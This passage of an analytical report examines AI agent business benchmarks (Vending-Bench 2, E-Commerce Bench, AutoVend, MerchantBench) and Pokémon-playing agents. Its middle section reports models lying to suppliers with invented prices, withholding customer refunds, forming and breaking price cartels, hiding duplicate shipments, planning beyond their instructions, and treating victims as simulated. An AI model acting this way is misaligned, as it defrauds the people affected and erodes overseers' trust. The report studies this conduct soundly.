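The usual 95% interval for the true difference then runs from about −$5,600 to +$6,100. If the figures are standard deviations, it runs from about −$2,400 to +$2,800. Either way, either model could be better by a wide margin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $245, Andon would need about 750 runs of each model if the figures are standard deviations, and five times as many on the other reading.

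It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Opus 5, although it made $4,333 more. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly $1,800 to $6,900, and Astra is ahead. If they are standard errors, the interval is about −$1,400 to +$10,100, which includes zero. Astra is clearly ahead of the lower-scoring Opus 4.7 in both cases, because Opus 4.7's results varied less from run to run.

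Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5 in the eleven runs, as Andon noted in its post of 24 September, but this is weak evidence that the newer model is worse at the task. Even if the true average of Opus 5.5 were exactly $9,235, the uncertainty about Opus 5 alone could account for the $1,947 difference. The gap between either model and Claude Fable 5.1, which averaged $5,422, is larger, but Andon gives no ± figure for that model.

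As with the first Vending-Bench, a few disastrous runs would make all these intervals less reliable. The leaderboard can also show a geometric mean, which a buyer who wants a reliable agent may prefer because it drops more than the ordinary mean when one run goes badly. For example, four runs ending at $12,000 and one at $2,000 have an ordinary mean of $10,000 and a geometric mean of about $8,400.

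### What a run costs

Evaluators stop at five or six runs because of the cost. Five runs of Astra cost about $4,050, and 750 runs at the price of Opus 5.5 would cost $357,000. Andon Labs calculates these figures without the discounts that developers give for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed. Much of an agent's input is repeated history, so the real bill could be much lower.

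Cost also changes which model looks best. Andon Labs notes that GPT-6 Sol scores 93% as much as Astra for about an eighth of the price. The simulation does not charge the agent for its own computation. If it did, Astra's lead over Sol would shrink from $1,087 to $381, much too small to confirm with a handful of runs. Opus 5.5 costs over four times as much as Sol and earns about a third less.

### How far away is $63,000?

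Andon Labs calculated that a "good" strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, which it gives as roughly $63,000 in a year, although the product is closer to $62,000. The remaining 63 days are presumably spent finding suppliers and learning what sells. Astra's score of $15,515 is about a quarter of Andon Labs' estimate, with an average gain of $41 a day.

At the $1.26 per item that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made in the first Vending-Bench, an agent would need more than 160 sales a day to earn $206 from one machine. The daily estimate must therefore depend on the strong assumption that the agent can sell more expensive goods, buy at much lower prices, or both.

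Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes Andon's scores, attributes the $63,000 estimate to "a strong human strategy" and concludes that the top models reach only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance". The comparison may well be right, but nobody appears to have published a human run of the full year. For now, the estimate reflects Andon's view that models have a lot of room to improve, but it can't show how far they are behind people.

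### A trend line through the record holders

Andon Labs also plots scores against the models' release dates and reports a gain of $822 a month, with an R² of 0.95, which means that a straight line accounts for 95% of the variation in the plotted scores. But the fit includes only models that set a new record, so the line has to rise whatever happens to the average model's score.

Record scores would rise through luck even if models did not improve. Suppose a company tested 60 equally good models one after another, and each model's average score had a standard error of $1,500. The best score so far would rise by about $3,500 on average between the first model and the last, so a rising line through the record holders would not be evidence of progress.

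The actual rise is too large for luck to fully explain. Futurism reported that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, against just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By September the record was almost twice the February figure. More than half of the increase since February came with a single model, Astra, so progress has not been a steady $822 a month.

The high R² is also weak evidence that the growth is linear. A straight line fitted to 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 has an R² of 0.96, even though those numbers accelerate. Forecasts depend heavily on whether the growth is linear or exponential. At $822 a month, the record would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. If it kept doubling as fast as it did between February and September, it would take about 15 months. The fit doesn't show which forecast is more likely, and both could be wrong.

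Andon's comparison of Chinese and Western models is even more fragile. Andon estimates that Chinese models are about 111 days behind but improving faster, at $1,047 a month, and projects that they will catch up in October 2027. At the Western rate, 111 days amounts to a gap of about $3,000, which the $225-a-month difference between the two rates would close in about 13 months. If the Chinese rate were just $100 a month lower, closing the gap would take two years. The Chinese trend line also includes only models that set a record, so GLM-5.3, which scored slightly less than GLM-5.2, has no effect on it.

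### When a language model plays the supplier

Evaluators can't repeat a run of Vending-Bench 2 exactly, because a language model writes the suppliers' e-mails. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, object that a supplier played by a language model changes its prices from run to run. An agent starts with only $500, so if it happens to get a good price in its first week, it can buy more stock for the second, and a small early difference can grow. They also point out that a persuasive agent might talk the supplier into selling below its lowest price. The benchmark would then partly reward skill at manipulating another language model.

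Their alternative gives the agent ¥100,000 (Chinese yuan) and a simulated year in which to run up to four online shops. For each supplier, a fixed program decides what price to offer, how far to come down and whether to accept, and a language model puts the decision into words. Persuasive wording has no effect on the program, which becomes firmer when the agent raises its offers quickly. The language model cannot change a price, because the software rejects any deal that doesn't match the program's current offer.

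Fixed prices also make it possible to measure bargaining separately from profit. If *v* is the market price of a product, *c* the lowest price the supplier would accept and *p* the price agreed, the agent's score for the deal is

(*v* − *p*) / (*v* − *c*)

One supplier, Ridge Express, opened at ¥149.81 for a product with a market price of ¥199.75 and a hidden minimum of ¥101.27. Accepting that offer would save ¥49.94 of a possible ¥98.48, for a score of about 0.51. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score across its deals of the 18 models tested, at 0.81, which would mean paying about ¥120 for this product. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the lowest average at 0.60, which would mean paying about ¥141.

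Fan and colleagues say that two runs with the same actions end with exactly the same amount of money. They conclude that differences in outcome come entirely from the agent's policy, not from chance. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the suppliers' wording and advertised delivery times still vary. The agent's own decisions also depend partly on chance, since a language model normally picks its words with some randomness and can act differently in identical situations.

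Scores still vary widely between runs of the same model when suppliers are fixed. GPT-5.5 averaged ¥702,000 over five runs, with a standard deviation of more than ¥600,000. In two of those runs it went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had reached its account. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same average, ¥259,000 and ¥258,000, so a leaderboard of averages would not show that Opus 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its five runs and Opus 4.7 in none.

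*AutoVend*, the simulation of 20 vending machines, gives more direct evidence about where the variation comes from. Shi and colleagues ran their scripted baseline with three random seeds, each producing different customer demand, and its results varied by only 1.1% of their average. They then ran each language model three times with a single seed, and the results varied by about 11% for the steadiest models and 46% for the least steady, Kimi K3. Most of the variation in that test therefore seems to come from the agents. This may also be true of Vending-Bench 2, but nobody can check without holding the suppliers constant.

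### Good bargaining does not guarantee profit

The highest earner in E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1.43 million. Its bargaining score was an unremarkable 0.67, and it came 16th of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers, who make up about a quarter of the list. Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet finished eighth. Sol made up for its losses by trading on a much larger scale, as its refund bill of ¥1.62 million suggests. Andon's observation that the top models buy well may therefore apply only to a business with one small machine and limited room to grow.

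Few agents learned from their own purchases. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat orders, in which an agent bought the same product from the same honest supplier again, and compared each price with the best one the agent had already obtained. They then shuffled the order of the prices to simulate an agent that learned nothing. Sixteen of the 18 models did worse than the shuffled version, so they tended to pay more as the year went on. The agents had permanent storage for notes but used it in only about 2% of their tool calls.

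The main exception was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which was also the most profitable model with openly available weights. Fan and colleagues mostly work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and they acknowledge that the model is their own. Their code is public, so others can check the result, but it would be more convincing if another group reproduced it.

A model's reasoning setting can also matter as much as the choice of model. GLM 5.2 averaged ¥301,000 at its "high" setting and ¥115,000 at "max", where it reasons for longer. Each setting had only five runs, but the difference is a reason not to treat a score as a fixed property of a model.

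### Scripts and people as comparisons

The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard ranks models only against each other, whereas AutoVend also compares them with a script. AutoVend's agents start with 40,000 yuan and buy from a catalogue at fixed prices, so they can't haggle. They have to divide stock from one warehouse among 20 sites for 180 days, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan.

| Agent | Mean final net assets (yuan) | Standard deviation |
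|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 34,090 |
| Scripted baseline | 210,970 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 16,700 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 27,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 11,330 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 41,750 |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the script in all three of its runs, while none of the other four models beat it in any of their twelve. The failures were mostly ordinary logistics mistakes. One DeepSeek agent paid 35 yuan to add four items to a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan in gross profit since the previous day's visit. A GLM agent tried to distribute more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the error, and made the same request five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, although Shi and colleagues caution that seasonal conditions had also changed.

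AutoVend's simulated demand also has some support from real sales. When Shi and colleagues replayed eight weeks of actual stock in 67 machines, total simulated sales came within 0.7% of the real total. The typical error for a single machine in a single week was much larger, about 47% of sales. Carrying forward sales from the previous four weeks gave an error of 56%. The test used reference prices throughout, so it could not check the assumed price elasticities.

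The best comparison with people comes from *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), in which agents run an online shop for a year. They start with ¥2,000 in cash and a ¥1,000 deposit, and sell goods from a catalogue of 98,843 real products. Suppliers don't negotiate, and the shop buys each item only when a customer orders it, so the difficulty lies in choosing products, setting prices and reacting to refunds and bad reviews that arrive weeks later.

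Three people with no experience of running an online shop finished with an average of ¥217,610. The best combination of model and harness, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max in a harness called Hermes, averaged ¥59,460, or 27% of that. Astra's share of Andon's $63,000 is similar, but this is probably a coincidence, since the tasks are different and only the ¥217,610 comes from actual people. The human average is uncertain because there were only three participants, but the gap is wide. A simple rule-based program did better than six of the 16 combinations tested.

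The Hermes harness, which adds code execution, planning and a memory to a minimal loop called ReAct, raised final assets by 53% on average. It nearly tripled Qwen3.7-Max's result but slightly lowered Kimi K2.6's. Qwen3.7-Max's three runs varied so much that its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged ¥52,930 in the same harness, could easily be luck. In E-Commerce Bench, Qwen3.7-Max came 13th of 18.

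MerchantBench also recorded whether agents kept working, which a bank balance doesn't measure. In the minimal harness, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active almost continuously all year and made 7,257 tool calls, compared with a human average of 8,311. It still earned less than a fifth as much as the human participants, so a lack of persistence was evidently not its main problem. The humans adjusted their product range to the season and moved to more expensive products as their cash grew, and they filled about 9,400 orders to Sol's 1,000.

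Other agents did lose coherence, though less dramatically than those of early 2025. Qwen3.7-Max, in the minimal harness, acted in 68% of its decision periods in the first quarter and 23% in the last quarter. A Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods, although it still had options. A Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty places in its shop until that day had passed.

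In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 came to believe that removing its weaker products would send more customers to the rest, and this belief stayed in its memory. It cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In the simulation, each product attracts its own customers, so every removal reduced sales.

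## Does profit measure competence or readiness to cheat?

An agent in Vending-Bench 2 can make money by dishonest means. In the system prompt, which it has published, Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. Paying a refund lowers that balance, and refusing one carries no obvious penalty. Inventing a quote from another supplier is free and may lower the price the agent pays for soda. If two models are equally good at running a shop, the one that lies and keeps customers' money may finish ahead, and readers of the leaderboard would mistake the difference for ability.

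Andon Labs did not design the benchmark to test honesty. In a 2026 talk, Petersson said that the company began to notice serious misconduct when it ran Claude Opus 4.6, although nobody had asked the model to collude or commit fraud. In one case that Claude World describes, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. The supplier cut its price by 40%, but Opus 4.6 had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

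### When is a false price a lie?

Language models often get figures wrong without intending to deceive. In its post of September 2026, Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule probably misses some lies. Suppose an agent paid $1.35 for a can two months ago and now claims to have paid $1.00. If the invoice is no longer in its context window, the claim counts as a lie only if the agent's reasoning shows that it made up the lower price on purpose.

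Some of the September cases are still clear. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. It also said the arrangement had lasted months, when it had lasted about three weeks. In another run, it paid $1.35 per soda and thirteen steps later told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The competing supplier matched the invented price.

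Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler to lower its price from $2.55 to $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler charged $2.45. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

These examples show that a model sometimes lies, but not that it lies more often than other models. According to Inc. Russia, Andon's researchers regard the benchmark as a source of individual observations, but not as a sufficient basis for comparing how trustworthy models are.

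### Rival machines on one street

Agents have more opportunities for misconduct in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench 2 in which several agents run separate machines at the same location. They can e-mail each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. In the games of July 2026, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because each used a human name. Agents could report rivals to the management, but it never acted on the reports. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) explains that every report received the same automatic reply, that management "may or may not" act on it.

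GPT-5.6 Sol started the first price agreement in those games, according to Inc. Russia. It proposed to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle wholesale, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so the next day Opus 5 matched Sol's price. Sol then complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified.

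Sol's one-cent cut made commercial sense because, as Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes, customers in Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose the three machines together sell 30 bottles a day, divided evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each agent sells 10 bottles at a profit of 65 cents each and earns $6.50. An agent that alone charges $2.14 sells all 30 at a profit of 64 cents each and earns $19.20. When the other two match its price, each earns $6.40, and any of them could again earn more by cutting another cent. A price agreement can therefore raise every agent's profit, but each agent gains by being the first to break it.

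Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of the July games. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It also tried to divide the market by product type. It sold goods to its competitors at a wholesale discount on the condition that they kept to retail prices that suited it. If they refused, it threatened a price war. It also planned to install a second machine, although its instructions covered only one.

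Opus 4.6 had already done some of this. It persuaded all three of its competitors, including another Claude model, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later, as Futurism reported.

In the September games, none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5's refusal to collude is a marked change from Opus 5, but the two models faced different rivals, and Opus 5.5 may have received fewer invitations to collude. However, Opus 5 had also proposed cartels itself.

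The instructions may also affect how agents behave. The prompt for the Arena games played by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page that summarises Anthropic's safety report on that model. Evaluators would have to keep such wording constant to compare models' conduct fairly.

### Does misconduct pay?

Cartels cannot explain any score on the single-player leaderboard, because an agent playing alone has no competitors to collude with. Opus 5 earned its record average of $11,182 playing alone, although TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both present it as a result from the competition.

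Withheld refunds affect both versions, but the sums in the July games were small. Over six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund e-mails and reasoned that doing so would save money and tokens. If Opus 5 had paid as much as Sol, it would have ended each game with about $108 less. TechFeed, summarising another outlet's report, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The $108 is roughly 1.5% of Opus 5's balance. The effect could be larger if Opus 5's customers had more valid claims than Sol's.

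Lies to suppliers can be worth more, because a lower price applies to every later order. On day 6, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier it was paying $1.00 per soda when it was actually paying $1.35. If an agent bought ten cans a day for the rest of the year, saving 35 cents per can would come to about $1,260, or 14% of Opus 5.5's average balance. But nobody knows what the new supplier would have charged without the lie. It might have offered $1.00 to any new customer who bargained.

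Comparing models that lie with models that don't is one way to check whether lying affects profit. The table includes the models for which Andon has published both a score and a description of how they deal with suppliers.

| Model | Mean balance playing alone | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None seen |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
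| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None seen |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None seen |

Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer, never lied, so a model can reach the top without lying. It may still have cheated in other ways, since an agent can withhold a refund without saying anything false. The six models that lied average $10,723, and the other three average $10,886. With so few models, a true difference of several thousand dollars in either direction would not be surprising. The other three also all come from OpenAI, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of honesty from other differences between OpenAI's models and the rest. The averages leave out Claude Opus 4.8, for which Andon reported no deception and a low score but no exact figure.

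### A more honest model that earned less

Opus 4.8's results best support the suspicion that honesty costs money. Andon found some price-fixing but none of the lying and power-seeking it had reported in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the model did much worse than its predecessors both alone and in Arena.

But Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 was incompetent in ways that had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and kept the price up even when sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

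Bargaining is harder to classify as competence or cheating. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and false quotes may have helped it do so. But it can evidently bargain well without deceiving anyone, because it was the best bargainer in E-Commerce Bench, where persuasive wording can't change a supplier's price.

Changing only the amount of reasoning also made a large difference. Opus 4.8 did much better at its "High" setting than at "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, and the harness had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon suspects this made the agent forget more. Petersson offers another explanation for the drop from Opus 4.7, which is that Anthropic had removed training meant to teach business skills. If he is right, that change could have both lowered profits and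 made the model less ruthless, without either effect causing the other.

The next model Andon described, Claude Fable 5, breaks the pattern. It went back to lying to suppliers and was the only model to initiate price collusion in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, yet it finished behind both, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In other business simulations that Andon ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent its competitors roughly six times as many e-mails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its e-mails concerned coordination.

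### The missing experiment

Comparing different models can't settle the question, because they differ in much more than honesty. An evaluator would need to run the same model with the usual prompt and again with added rules, such as bans on making false claims, refusing valid refunds and fixing prices with competitors. No such experiment on Vending-Bench appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which language models manage other AI systems. TechRepublic reports that an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. That suggests that rules in a prompt can change conduct, but the test didn't measure how much money such rules would cost a vending business.

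The experiment would be affordable with a cheap model. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $1,000 would require about 69 runs with each prompt, assuming single runs have a standard deviation of $2,094, the ± figure for Opus 5. With GPT-6 Sol, at $104 a run, the experiment would cost around $14,000. If the ± figure is a standard error instead, the total rises to about $72,000.

Even then, besides preventing lies, the added rules might make an agent too cautious to bargain hard, or alert it that someone is testing its ethics. An evaluator could avoid this by changing the simulation instead of the prompt. Suppliers could ignore any quote that comes without proof, and the software could automatically deduct valid refunds from the account. If a model's balance barely changed under these conditions, its misconduct had earned it little.

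### Do the models think it is a game?

How much the misconduct matters outside the benchmark depends partly on whether the agents believe they are harming anyone. They often recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". On this view, an agent that lies in Vending-Bench resembles a person who bluffs at poker, which nobody would treat as a reason to refuse to do business with them.

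The comparison with poker is imperfect, since poker players have agreed to let each other bluff. In the Vending-Bench 2 prompt, the agent is Charles Paxton, who manages a machine in San Francisco for a company called Vendings and Stuff. The prompt contains no mention of a game and no permission to lie. We would still expect an employee with these instructions to know that fraud is not allowed.

The models also behave as if some actions were off limits even in a simulation. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to induce it, and Opus 5.5 kept rejecting cartels while it lied to suppliers. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later moved towards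 similar arrangements. If the agents were simply playing, they would have no need to refuse some actions or to look for ways around their own objections.

Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that is seriously harmful, since outright fraud is easier to spot than a quiet agreement on prices. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning fits this idea. Before joining one cartel, it considered whether it would "get reported for" collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Another time, it declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to collude on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

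A less worrying explanation for the same pattern is that developers may have trained the models extensively to refuse insurance fraud and hardly at all on quotes in wholesale bargaining. The models would then be following habits from training rather than calculating their chances of being caught. Their written reasoning can't show which explanation is right, because the reason a model gives may not be what produced its choice.

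Petersson accepts that the setting is artificial but doesn't think that's a reason to dismiss the results. According to Inc. Russia, he argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, whereas nobody has shown that current models can reliably tell them apart. A real supplier's e-mail may look much like a simulated one to an agent that sees only text. Even a model that would treat real customers fairly could therefore cheat them if it wrongly concluded that they were simulated. This is a good argument for caution, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often models would make that mistake.

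To reduce the problem, Petersson copies a real business that an agent already runs, including the agent's full history, and continues from that point in simulation. He reports that agents then show far fewer signs of recognising the simulation, especially in the first few turns. On stage, he asked an agent in a fresh copy of Andon's San Francisco shop whether it was in a simulation, and it answered that it was running a real shop. An agent that suspected a test might give the same answer. It would be more convincing if the agent paid the same share of refunds in the copy as it had in the real shop, and was as honest with suppliers.

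## How do language models play Pokémon, and how far have they got?

In Pokémon, an agent's score is how far it gets in the game. The game mostly tests whether the agent can read the screen, find its way around, remember what it has tried and notice when a plan isn't working, and it requires little commercial skill. The agent has no suppliers to deceive or refunds to withhold, so the doubts about misconduct in Vending-Bench hardly arise.

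### What the game asks of a player

*Pokémon Red* shows its world from above, as a grid of tiles. The player's character starts in his bedroom, leaves home and receives a first Pokémon from a scientist, Professor Oak. He then walks from town to town through woods and caves, where wild Pokémon attack and other trainers challenge him. Battles are fought in turns, and on each one the player picks an attack, uses an item, switches Pokémon or tries to run. Eight towns have a gym, where the player earns a badge by beating the leader. After the eighth badge, the player crosses a last cave, Victory Road, and has to beat four expert trainers and the champion.

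Much of the map is closed at first. Small trees block some paths until the player has a Pokémon that can cut them down, and other paths require one that can swim or push boulders. The item that teaches one of these abilities may be in a different part of the map, and the player may pass it hours before needing it.

| Part of the game | What the player has to do | Main abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Towns and routes | Recognise doors, people and obstacles, and search for the way on | Vision, systematic exploration |
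| Battles | Choose attacks and look after limited health | Short-term reasoning |
| Training a team | Win fights while moving through the story | Pursuing two goals at once |
| Blocked paths | Fetch an item in one place to make progress in another | Memory, long-term planning |
| Mazes and switches | Work out what each switch or moving floor tile does | Spatial reasoning, accurate notes |
| Boulder puzzles | Push a boulder onto a switch without trapping it | Vision, planning several moves ahead |

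Julian Bradshaw, who followed the stream closely, wrote in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (early 2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fairly good at battles and bad at most other parts of the game. He put an average human playthrough at 26 hours, but later acknowledged that this figure leans towards people who play a lot of games. A beginner might well take longer.

Agents have also played *Pokémon Blue*, *Crystal* and *FireRed*. *Blue* is almost identical to *Red*, while *Crystal* is longer and more complex. *FireRed* is a later remake with the same story as the original, according to Bulbapedia's *Pokémon FireRed and LeafGreen Versions*.

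### One turn of Claude Plays Pokémon

David Hershey has changed his harness many times, but the version of early 2025 shows how such systems work. When Claude is in Mt. Moon, for example, the harness sends it a screenshot and text from the game's memory that lists the character's floor and coordinates, his badges, money and items, and the health and attacks of each Pokémon. Engadget reports that Hershey gave Claude access to the game's memory because misreading the screen confused it so easily. The harness also marks the tiles the character can walk on, and includes Claude's instructions, its notes and the recent history of the run in the same message.

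Claude then briefly writes out its reasoning. In one example, a wild Pokémon called Zubat interrupted Claude on its way to tile (24, 24), and Claude decided to flee to save its resources. Claude next calls one of three tools. An emulator tool presses a list of buttons in order. A navigator takes the coordinates of a tile on the current screen and moves the character there by the shortest route. The third tool adds, edits or deletes notes.

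The harness carries out the request and takes another screenshot, and the next turn begins. Claude receives no images between the two screenshots. If the character walks into a tree, the only sign of it is that he is still in the same place.

A full game produces far more text than the 200,000 tokens that fit in Claude's context window. So after a set number of turns, the harness had Claude summarise recent events, then replaced the history with the summary. The harness kept Claude's notes, and a second model checked them for contradictions and gaps and sent Claude its comments. Claude lost any information it had left out of both the summary and the notes, even if that information later turned out to be important.

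### The record from February 2025 to June 2026

In the table, a step is one round of reasoning followed by an action. Harnesses differ in how much they help, so the third column gives only a rough description.

| Date | Model and game | Help from the harness | Result | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red* | Game data, short-range navigator | Third badge | About 35,000 steps |
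| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue* | Game data, text map, helpers for routes and puzzles; changed during the run | Completed | 106,505 steps, 813 hours |
| Begun May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue* | Final version of the same harness | Completed | 406.5 hours |
| 2025 | o3, *Red* | More than Claude had | Completed | 18,184 steps |
| 2025 | GPT-5, *Red* | More than Claude had | Completed | 6,470 steps |
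| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1, *Crystal* | Map that fills in during exploration, navigator | Completed | 9,454 steps, 108 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, *Red* | Game data, simple tools | Stuck in Victory Road | 230,000 steps |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, *Red* | Game data, simple tools | Stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, *Red* | As before, plus zoom and saved screenshots | Completed | – |
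| June 2026 (announced) | Claude Fable 5, *FireRed* | Screenshots only | Completed | Not published |

Step counts are hard to compare between runs. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* treats the 6,470 steps as paces walked by the character. This is almost certainly wrong, because the game is far too large to cross in so few paces. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a later post by Bradshaw and a friend, counts GPT-5.1's steps in *Crystal* as rounds of reasoning. These averaged about 41 seconds each, compared with 27 seconds in Gemini's first run. A step can also contain one button press or many. Hershey let Opus 4.7 queue longer sequences than earlier models, so a lower step count for it could still involve more button presses.

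Gemini's improvement from 813 to 406.5 hours has several possible causes. Joel Zhang, the independent developer who built the Gemini harness, kept adding to it during the first run as problems came up. He had finished it by the second run, and Google had also released a newer version of the model. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the second run was faster even though the agent took a detour through a difficult optional cave.

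The Claude runs are easier to compare with each other because Hershey kept his harness fairly simple throughout. A year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's run, Opus 4.6 won all eight badges and reached Victory Road in about as many steps as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed to win its third badge. For most of that year, though, the newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) got no further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although they were quicker to reach the places where they got stuck. Milestones can therefore hide real improvement while models are stuck at a single obstacle, and make the progress look more sudden than it was when a model gets past it.

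Opus 4.7 completed *Red* in May 2026, a year after Gemini completed *Blue*. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, the next post in Bradshaw's series, attributes the success to many small improvements and does not claim a large jump in intelligence. About two months before Opus 4.7's success, Gemini had completed *Blue* again with a harness more like Claude's. This harness no longer provided a ready-made map or helpers for routes and puzzles, but Gemini could still write its own pathfinding programs.

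A month later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 had finished *FireRed* using raw screenshots, with no map, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the same game even with extra tools. Anthropic published a time-lapse video but no step count, cost, code or number of attempts.

In July, an independent developer tested the claim in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. At each turn, the model received only a screenshot, its own notes and the recent history. Playing a Chinese translation of *FireRed*, Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. It had almost reached Mt. Moon when the run ended at the preset limit of 2,000 turns. The result makes Anthropic's claim more credible, but it comes from one attempt at the easiest part of the game.

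The developer estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars. The developer bases this on the ratio of the 19 minutes that passed on the in-game clock to a human playthrough of about 25 hours, but that ratio gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800. Multiplying the figures for the first badge by eight gives about 14,000 turns and $520. These estimates do not establish what Anthropic's run cost.

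### How the agents lost time

Most of what we know about the failures comes from people who watched the streams. Their accounts show how individual failures developed, but nobody appears to have counted the failures systematically, and the most memorable ones may not be the most common.

Early models could hardly read the screen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mistook ordinary houses for Pokémon Centers, where players heal their Pokémon, and sometimes mistook its own character for someone else. By late 2025, Opus 4.5 recognised important buildings at once but still overlooked things when searching for something else. In the hideout of Team Rocket, the game's criminal gang, arrows on the floor send the character sliding across the room. Opus 4.5 visited the spot next to the correct arrows dozens of times but seemed to notice them on fewer than five visits. It was trying to reach a goal to its right, and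 the arrows were on its left. It spent about 9,000 steps on this problem and at one point mistook a grey wall for the elevator it was looking for.

Agents also got stuck in loops. One run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed because the agent never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. It kept entering the same buildings and reporting that the game might be broken, and Hershey abandoned the run at 35,000 steps. Opus 4.5 spent four days, or about 8,000 steps, circling the fourth gym in search of an open path. It tried to cut through the roof, although the tree it needed to cut was in plain view. It eventually left to do something else, and when it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

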